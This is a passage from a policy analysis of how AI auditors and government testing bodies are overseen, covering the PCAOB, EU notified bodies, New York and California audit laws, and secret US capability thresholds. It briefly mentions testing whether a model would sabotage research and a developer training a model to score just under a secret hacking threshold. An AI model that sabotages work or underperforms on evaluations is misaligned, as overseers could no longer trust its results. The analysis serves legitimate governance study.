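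A review date would help with standards that are weak or outdated when they take effect. Under the shortcut of October 2025, JTC 21 is to start the next version immediately after publication. A fixed date for that version would keep JTC 21 from deferring the postponed comments indefinitely. Reviews every year or two would suit a field in which a hard test can become easy within months, but each review reopens the text to changes, and the richest participants can best afford to attend every round.

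### Who may read the rules?

National bodies sell standards, and shops also offered EN 18286 for sale. The Court of Justice's judgment of 5 March 2024 in the Public.Resource.Org case gave people who can't pay another way to read some of them. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards. The court ruled that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

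The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but says the duty begins only when the reference appears in the Official Journal. The reference to EN 18286 appeared there in October 2026. Those for the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity have not, so researchers such as Zhao can still read these drafts only through the public enquiry or if someone is willing to share them. A right to request a copy is also less convenient than a free download. Standards bodies rely on sales for income, so governments that want every harmonised standard to be free online may have to replace some of that money.

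The judgment does not settle who may see the records of how a standard was developed. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the organisations involved, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal the names or employers of other participants. The Commission argues that minutes and drafts are not law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Commercial harm is a better reason for withholding a text they intend to sell than for withholding a list of participants' employers.

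Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho told the Commission's president in a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Commission's reply was detailed but left important questions about transparency. She noted that the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Her inquiry was still open in October 2026. An applicant whom Calder's tool rejects can therefore ask the Commission for the text of EN 18286, but has no established right to learn who argued for which clause.

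## Who audits the auditors?

A standard such as EN 18286 protects a rejected job applicant only if someone competent checks that Calder follows it. Suppose an audit firm called Tarn has checked and found no problems. Customers, insurers and courts may rely on Tarn's report, but most of them can't tell whether Tarn spent three months on it or three days, so somebody else has to check Tarn's work.

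Governments have five main tools for this:

- Registration tells the state who sells audits, and the state can ban anyone who hasn't registered. It does not show that the firms on the list are any good.
- Accreditation is formal recognition, revocable for cause, that an auditing body is competent and independent. It judges Tarn as a firm, not each of its audits.
- Inspection means that an overseer opens the files of finished audits and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions.
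- Liability lets people who relied on a careless audit, or suffered harm because of it, sue the auditor.
- Removal takes away the auditor's right to work.

Most of these achieve little alone. The threat of removal did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, because hardly anyone repeated their readings.

Inspecting a random sample of audits is better at catching repeated failures than single lapses. Suppose an auditor completes ten audits a year and an overseer inspects three at random. If the auditor botched one of the ten, the overseer has a 30% chance of picking it. If the auditor botched five, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8), or about 92%. There are so few frontier developers that an overseer of AI auditors could probably inspect every audit.

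### The overseer of American accountants

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. After the frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator, appoints its members and approves its rules and budget.

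Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it has more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose some audits that look risky and others at random, read the auditor's working papers and question the staff. The PCAOB can fine firms, bar individuals and cancel a firm's registration.

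The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors, gets most of its money, roughly $400 million in 2025, from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. A listed company's share of the fee depends on its stock market value, so it can't pay less by hiring a lenient auditor. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

There is fairly good evidence that inspections improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries that refused to let its inspectors in. Both groups audited US-listed companies. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences did not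 exist before the inspections began. However, countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, and more warnings are only an indirect sign of better work.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits after a company's auditor came under inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Inspections may also have driven out weak audit firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted over 600 small auditors that left the market after the reform, and judged them to be of lower quality than those that stayed.

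The system still misses many problems. The PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures probably overstate the overall rate, because inspectors look for risky audits. But in 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a Colorado firm that the PCAOB had registered and inspected, and whose deficient work had gone into more than 1,500 filings.

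Auditors can also game the inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were about to examine. KPMG staff then revised the files for those audits. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges. This is the same problem as a developer seeing benchmark questions in advance, and an overseer of AI auditors would need to protect its inspection plans similarly.

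Another weakness is that the law requires the PCAOB to keep criticism of a firm's general quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix problems, but anyone choosing an auditor during those months doesn't know about them. The published part of an inspection report also doesn't name the firm's clients, so investors can't tell which companies' accounts were poorly audited.

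### Breast implants and the notified bodies

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies check certain products before manufacturers may sell them. National authorities designate and supervise these bodies, while the manufacturer chooses and pays the one it uses. The AI Act uses the same arrangement for some biometric systems.

From 1997, the German testing group TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design file and audited the quality system, but it announced its visits and did not test the implants. For years PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. Employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The French medicines agency discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By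 then, some 300,000 to 400,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too. In the Schmitt case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the law did not generally oblige notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. An auditor could therefore follow the rules and still miss the fraud. French appeal courts nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud was discovered.

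AI auditors run the same risk if Calder chooses which version of Orrin they test. The equivalent of surprise visits and production-line samples is to test the model that customers use, without warning Calder first.

The case also shows the limits of liability. TÜV Rheinland is large enough to pay damages, but an evaluator with 20 employees could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore not deter a small evaluator in proportion to the possible harm. If the threat were large enough, small evaluators might instead leave the field.

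The leniency went beyond one firm. In 2012, reporters working with the *BMJ*, a medical journal, invented a maker of artificial hips, gave its product dangerous flaws and approached notified bodies. Some were willing to help bring the hip to market. A manufacturer needed only one approval to sell throughout the EU, so a strict body in one country could not keep out a product that a lax body elsewhere had approved.

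The EU then tightened its rules. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, and officials from the Commission and other member states help assess the bodies before a country designates them. Fewer organisations qualified at first, which contributed to long queues, and in 2023 the EU gave many manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. A government that suddenly demands far better AI auditors could also have to choose between making developers wait for them and postponing the audit requirement.

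### New York's audits without an overseer

New York City tried requiring audits without closely overseeing the auditors. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool selects members of different groups. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The city also does not register or accredit the auditors.

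For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posted no audit uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Some employers may also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and then decided that the law did not apply to them.

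In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a report on the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. The city's helpline staff misdirected about three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls on the subject. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

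An applicant rarely knows that software ranked her, so complaints were likely to be rare. The penalties were also low, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Local Law 144 failed mostly because employers could avoid an audit too easily, so the quality of the auditors had little chance to matter. Registration would not have fixed that. Requiring employers to report every hiring tool to the city, including those they consider exempt, would at least have given officials a list to check.

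### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California adopted two laws on who may audit AI, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several earlier bills that lost such a requirement on their way through the legislature. One was SB 53, an early version of which would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Business groups had objected that the profession hardly existed and had no common standards. The two new laws partly address that objection.

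SB 813 changed so much that some descriptions of it are wrong. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the 2025 version let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. A lenient certifier could therefore have missed a danger and also weakened victims' claims.

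Later versions replaced this with a state commission on AI standards. By July 2026, it was to have seven members and write both minimum and advanced standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, although the site's summary still describes the commission.

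The agency must write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An IVO may take a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result. The IVO must also be free of the company's control and have no "operational or management dependence" on it.

The phrase "operational dependence" could be hard to apply. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used a model from the same family as the agents they were studying. They could probably have paid for a smaller inquiry themselves, but not easily for this one. The agency would have to decide in its criteria whether accepting the free processing counts as operational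 dependence.

IVOs will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods, governance and funding sources, but the law doesn't require them to include the results of their assessments. The law lists reasons for suspending or removing an IVO, including conflicts of interest, poor records and misleading audit reports, but doesn't require the agency to inspect finished audits. Without inspections, officials would learn of a misleading report mainly from a complaint, a whistleblower or an accident.

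Under the law, an audit is also relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI. This gives developers some reason to volunteer for audits, but it also gives Calder a reason to prefer whichever IVO is most likely to write a helpful one.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether Calder follows its published safety framework, as SB 53 requires, would probably count as such an audit, but a voluntary test of whether Orrin can break into networks might not.

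Registered auditors must describe their methods, keep their evidence for ten years and state in every report what they could not examine. They may not audit systems they designed. Someone who left Calder less than 12 months ago may not audit work they were responsible for there. According to CalMatters, earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so Tarn's lead auditor could start talks with Calder the day after signing the report.

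The report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are exempt from the law's independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicate supervision, but a board used to financial statements may struggle to judge a test of an AI model.

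### Who wanted the laws

In California, an outside group that promotes a bill can act as its official sponsor. Fathom, Andrew Freedman's non-profit, sponsored SB 813. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, supporters of the July version included the philanthropic Omidyar Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, children's and privacy groups, and Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. The technology trade association TechNet opposed it, warning that each state would define good practice differently. The Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers made changes. These positions concern the commission, so they may not apply to the final law.

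AB 1405 had no outside sponsor. A Senate Judiciary Committee analysis lists Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition as supporters and industry associations as opponents. The Business Software Alliance (2025) also opposed it. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, announced its support in *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025).

Audit firms know the problems of their trade, but they also gain from a law that makes their product more respectable, and established firms gain if entry becomes harder. So far, the new rules don't seem to favor them. Registration is cheap because the state may charge no more than its reasonable costs, and nobody has to buy an audit. Self-interest is a greater risk in SB 813's working groups, which will help identify standards and must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These engineers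 would have the same mix of expertise and self-interest as those on Europe's standards committees.

### Audits without licences, and licences without audits

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. The bill requires developers of large frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, and to give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. California declined to require such audits. The auditor needs no special licence but must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for AI.

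Federal lawmakers have proposed mandatory audits by licensed auditors, as in the FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire licensed IVOs. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June, would require audits twice a year. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and discipline the auditors and receive their results.

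Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice are expected to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception accounts for the small number of qualified evaluators, but a company could also qualify for it because its terms were too poor to attract one.

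ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that the EU rejected as a basis for its own rules. National accreditation bodies use it to decide whether a certifier has competent staff and spends enough time on each audit, so a system for auditing auditors already exists. But ISO/IEC 42001, like EN 18286, covers procedures, so a certifier could award a certificate without testing Orrin.

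| Rule | Who must undergo an audit | Who audits | Independence rules | What the public or state sees | Who can act against an auditor or developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | Nobody | IVOs that the state designates | Fee may not depend on the result; no control by or operational dependence on the client | Designation criteria; yearly reports to the state on IVOs' methods and funding | The Government Operations Agency can suspend or remove an IVO |
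| AB 1405 (California) | Nobody | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | No auditing one's own work; no job talks during the audit; 12-month gap for a client's former staff | Auditors' details and methods; the report itself goes to the client | The agency can remove auditors or refer them to the Attorney General; the accountancy board handles accountants |
| SB 315 (Illinois, as passed) | Large frontier developers, every year | A third party the developer hires | Auditor must disclose conflicts and how it manages them | A high-level summary; state authorities can read the full report | State authorities, which have access to the report; there is no auditor's licence to revoke |
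| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The largest developers | Licensed IVOs that developers hire | Unclear | Unclear | The licensing authority can revoke a licence |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Licensed IVOs that developers hire | The federal Center sets rules on qualifications and conflicts | Summaries of combined findings; the Center receives the results | The Center can revoke licences and refer cases to the Attorney General |
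| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | Outside evaluators that developers choose | Evaluators must be independent and qualified, and protect confidential information | Reports go to the AI Office; summaries where needed | The AI Office can fine developers that breach the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Nobody; companies seek certificates voluntarily | Accredited certifiers | Certifiers may not also advise a client on the system they certify | Whether a certificate is valid | The accreditation body can suspend or withdraw accreditation |

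Illinois would require Calder to hire an auditor but would do little to ensure that Tarn is competent. California will check Tarn's credentials but won't require Calder to hire an auditor at all. The two systems could work together, because an Illinois auditor could also hold a Californian designation, but Calder doesn't have to choose one that does.

None of the rules in the table clearly requires an overseer to redo a sample of finished audits of AI models. Gujarat introduced this check as one of its changes, and the PCAOB does something close to it. The federal draft comes nearest, since the Center would receive the results and could compare auditors. The Center would also need the underlying records, because it could not tell from a summary whether an auditor had tried Orrin once or ten times per network.

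### What California's experts recommended

Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and required the agency to finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also convened experts to recommend stronger laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with the state's emergency services office and four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

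The report would make the voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set baseline safety standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures and assess large developers throughout training and release. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the IVOs would give state regulators their unredacted findings. This would close one of the largest gaps in SB 813, under which the state sees an auditor's methods but not its results.

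The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Banning fees would not remove that pressure, since METR already takes no fees. Assigning auditors might remove it, if they also had a legal right of access.

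Another recommendation is to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. Auditors could benefit if they are allowed to run tests there, but the surcharge would add more to the cost of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one. The PCAOB's fee avoids this problem because it depends on a company's size rather than how much auditing it buys.

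Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature adopts them, and lawmakers could introduce new bills starting 7 December.

### Would licensed verifiers compete to be lenient?

The idea behind IVOs resembles one that Hadfield, one of the four advisers, had developed with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2019) argue that governments understand AI less well than companies do and write rules slowly. In their scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that compete to find the best way to achieve it. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators but may choose which. The government checks whether each regulator achieves the outcome and can revoke its licence if it does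 not.

Unlike a government office, private regulators compete, which should give them a reason to invent cheaper and more accurate tests. If Tarn could examine Orrin in five days as reliably as its rivals do in 20, Calder would gladly pay for it and the public would lose nothing. But Calder may also prefer Tarn because it finds fewer problems.

Car owners in New York State faced a similar choice. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private, state-licensed garages. Garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state had capped the price of a test, which limited price competition and may have made leniency a more tempting way to attract business. AI audits have no such cap, but an AI developer has far more at stake in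 a pass than a driver has and can learn more about each auditor's habits.

Defenders of regulatory markets reply that the government would judge private regulators by outcomes, so lenient ones would lose their licences. Judging by outcomes works for frequent, visible harms but much less well for rare disasters. If cars under one regulator crash twice as often as cars under the others, officials will soon see that in the data. But suppose careful verifiers keep the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, while Tarn's leniency doubles it to 0.2%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%, under a careful verifier and 0.998⁵, or 99.0%, under Tarn, so the government would almost certainly see the same clean record in both cases.

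For such risks, officials have to examine the verifiers' work instead of waiting for results. They could repeat a sample of tests, or give every verifier the same model with a known flaw and see who finds it. The second method would also help with the few-clients problem, because it compares verifiers on identical work. Governments would still need some of the expertise whose absence was the reason for using private regulators, but checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than conducting them all. Verifiers could also supply their records in a form that makes tests easy to repeat.

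Officials could also reduce the rewards for leniency by setting the minimum tests themselves. Verifiers could then compete on price, speed and additional tests, but Tarn could not win Calder's business by trying each network only once. California's November report proposes something similar, with the state writing the baseline standards. It also suggests that officials assign auditors, which would reduce the rewards for leniency further but weaken the competition meant to improve verifiers.

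The threat to remove an auditor's licence is credible only if other auditors can take over its work. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four firms audited most large American companies, and regulators have had reason to fear losing another. AI auditing could reach that point much sooner. If only two organisations can test Orrin for biological risks, a regulator that removes one leaves the other with no competitor and a long queue of audits. Fines, compulsory repeat audits and bans on individuals would give an overseer lesser penalties to use before removing a licence.

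AVERI has proposed an auditor of auditors for frontier AI. Judging by the PCAOB's record, such a body would need a right to read auditors' files, funding from a levy that doesn't depend on which auditor a developer picks, and penalties milder than removal. It would also need the developer's cooperation, because Tarn's evidence about Orrin includes Calder's secrets. Developers that already worry about admitting auditors would have to admit inspectors too, although the inspectors could read the files on Calder's premises.

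Such an overseer would probably recruit from the same few dozen organisations it inspects, and its staff might hope to return to them. It would also depend on the politicians who created it. In 2025, the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC. The plan failed in the Senate, but the PCAOB came close to losing its independence despite having its own levy and two decades of inspections behind it.

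## Can government testing bodies stay independent and open to scrutiny?

An overseer that repeats Tarn's tests needs staff who can test models, and three public bodies already have such staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as Orrin.

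| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decisions; no statute sets out its duties | Executive decisions; no statute sets out its duties | The AI Act and a Commission decision |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a loan | £66 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Power to compel access | None | None | Can demand documents and access to models |
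| Publication | Stopped issuing model assessments in June 2026 | Publishes research and some test results | No general duty to publish test results |
| Who can change its mandate or leadership | The administration | Ministers | Parliament and Council can change its powers; the Commission runs the office |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at about eight times. The estimates differ mostly because of the loan, which adds about $5 million to CAISI's budget this year. The British institute also has more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none. Readers have no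 way to know whether CAISI reported problems privately.

Only the AI Office can force a developer to cooperate. It can demand documents, and if those don't settle whether a company is complying, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the office will use them. The office answers to the Commission, a political body that wants Europe's AI industry to grow and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

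In the United States, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's current duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed putting CAISI in another department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but the administration could still replace a director whose findings it disliked unless the law also protected directors from dismissal.

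### New names and new tests

Both national institutes began as "AI Safety Institutes". The British government renamed its institute in February 2025, saying the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the exclusion of bias. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and gave CAISI the added tasks of assessing foreign models and opposing burdensome foreign rules. Many observers inferred that both governments now cared more about competing in AI than about making it safe.

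The institutes' tests seem to have changed less than the language used to describe their work. A year after it was renamed, the British institute tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage research, which is as much a safety question as a security one. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had continued to test frontier models as it did under President Biden. But CAISI added a new kind of test in September 2025, when it measured how often models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated the Chinese government's narratives, as well as how capable and secure they were.

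Dropped tests are harder to notice than new ones. Neither institute has published a full list of its tests before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether staff quietly dropped any. Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Without such a list, outsiders will have to guess what that change means too.

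### The order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave much of the work of judging dangerous models to security agencies. Its text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never mentions CAISI, though agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce through NIST's director. It sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.
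2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets that threshold.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

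The government's 30-day access period ends when the other partners get the model, not at public release, as much of the press reported. For example, if Calder plans to give Orrin to selected banks and hospitals on 1 June and to the public on 1 July, the government's access could begin on 2 May, 60 days before the public release.

The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. An abandoned draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). OpenAI wanted a stricter system, in which CAISI would have to test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI has genuine safety concerns but would also benefit,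 because large companies can afford compulsory reviews more easily than their rivals.

The administration says it completed the voluntary framework by 1 August, but it has not published it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four agencies on 1 September to obtain the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind the framework. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) presents the group's argument that the executive branch now influences, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release their products.

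The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners. The government's reasons included national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite reaching an agreement with the group in September.

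### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The questions need protection for the same reason as any reserve set. The case for hiding the threshold is that a developer might aim just below it. If Calder knew that models were covered once they broke into 5 of 50 networks, it could train its model Orrin to stop at 4.

A secret threshold makes this harder but not impossible, because developers can learn something about it from each decision. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers. If Calder submitted several versions of Orrin and learned each one's score and whether it was covered, it could halve the range of possible thresholds each time. Six well-chosen versions would be enough to find any threshold between 1 and 50, though Calder would struggle to produce versions with exactly the scores it needed. It can avoid review much more easily by not asking for one, because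 the framework is voluntary. Preventing developers from gaming the threshold would be a much stronger reason for secrecy if the reviews were compulsory.

When the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has changed. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that classification may let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling or consulting the public. Officials could raise Orrin's limit from 5 to 15 because companies complained about delays, or lower it to catch a company they disliked.

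The second possibility worries people who otherwise want little regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. This dispute does not show that anyone has misused the threshold, but a public rule would make misuse easier to detect.

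The White House has also withheld information that it does not consider classified. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* said the government would not necessarily share information with everyone just because it was unclassified. That is a much weaker reason for secrecy than protecting hacking questions. Publishing the rules for taking part, for instance, would not help anyone break into a network.

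### Checking a threshold without publishing it

Governments don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They could combine several partial solutions:

- **Legislative oversight.** Selected members of Congress could read the benchmark and ask why the threshold had changed. But they depend on the executive for information. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, a Reuters investigation, reports that lawmakers briefly stopped receiving some intelligence reports after American military action in Iran and Venezuela.
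- **An inspector general.** This is an investigator inside an agency who reports to both its head and Congress. An inspector general could compare past decisions with the rules in force at the time. Presidents can try to remove inspectors, however, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.
- **Cleared outside reviewers.** Experts with security clearances could read the secret material and publish a short conclusion. They might hesitate to criticise a government that can take their clearances away. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that dismissals and revoked clearances are teaching American intelligence staff to keep silent. She was herself dismissed from the National Security Council.
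- **Delayed publication.** The NSA could publish each threshold two years after replacing it. That would be too late to affect the release of Orrin, but officials would know that they would eventually have to defend their decision.
- **Published methods with secret questions.** The NSA could disclose how many tasks the benchmark has, how many tries a model gets and how it scores them. Outsiders could then find some faults without seeing a single question. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told Associated Press that a test which checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss serious mistakes it made along the way.

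Cleared reviewers could detect a weaker threshold using reference models. Suppose the NSA sets aside ten existing models when it creates the benchmark and promises never to replace them. The models break into 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 20 and 31 of the 50 secret networks. A limit of 5 covers the six models that break into more than five networks.

A year later, officials raise the limit to 15. The reviewers apply the new rule to the same ten models and publish one sentence: "The threshold changed in March, and it now covers three of our ten reference models instead of six." Readers learn that the rule has become looser without seeing the limit or any of the questions.

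The same check would let reviewers clear officials who had a good reason for the change. Suppose officials replaced the networks with easier ones, on which every model scores about three times as high, up to the maximum of 50. The model that broke into 6 networks would now break into 18, and those that broke into 4 would break into 12. A limit of 15 would still cover six models, so the reviewers could report that the rule was about as strict as before. If officials left the limit at 5 but made the networks harder, reviewers could detect the change because the rule would cover fewer models.

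The government would have to keep the names of the reference models secret, because developers could otherwise test the same models and estimate the threshold. Reviewers would also need a list of every model the government had assessed, so that officials could not secretly exempt a favoured company's model without changing the rule. To protect the reviewers, a congressional committee could appoint them, and the government could be required to announce whenever it revoked a reviewer's clearance. These measures would not prevent a bad threshold, but they would give Congress and the public a reason to ask about one.

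### Dependence on companies and politicians

Public funding means that government testers don't need fees from the companies they test, but in the US and the UK they still need those companies' permission. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's institute test their models in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in 2026. A company that disliked the results could stop cooperating. The UK institute had only three working days with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and no law entitled it to more.

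A tester with influence over releases may get even less cooperation. AI analysts cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, said the June order could complicate release plans if companies feared that security officials would slow them down.

Staff also move between the institutes and the companies they test. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Recusal rules like Apollo's would let an institute hire such people for their expertise while keeping them out of tests of their former employers.

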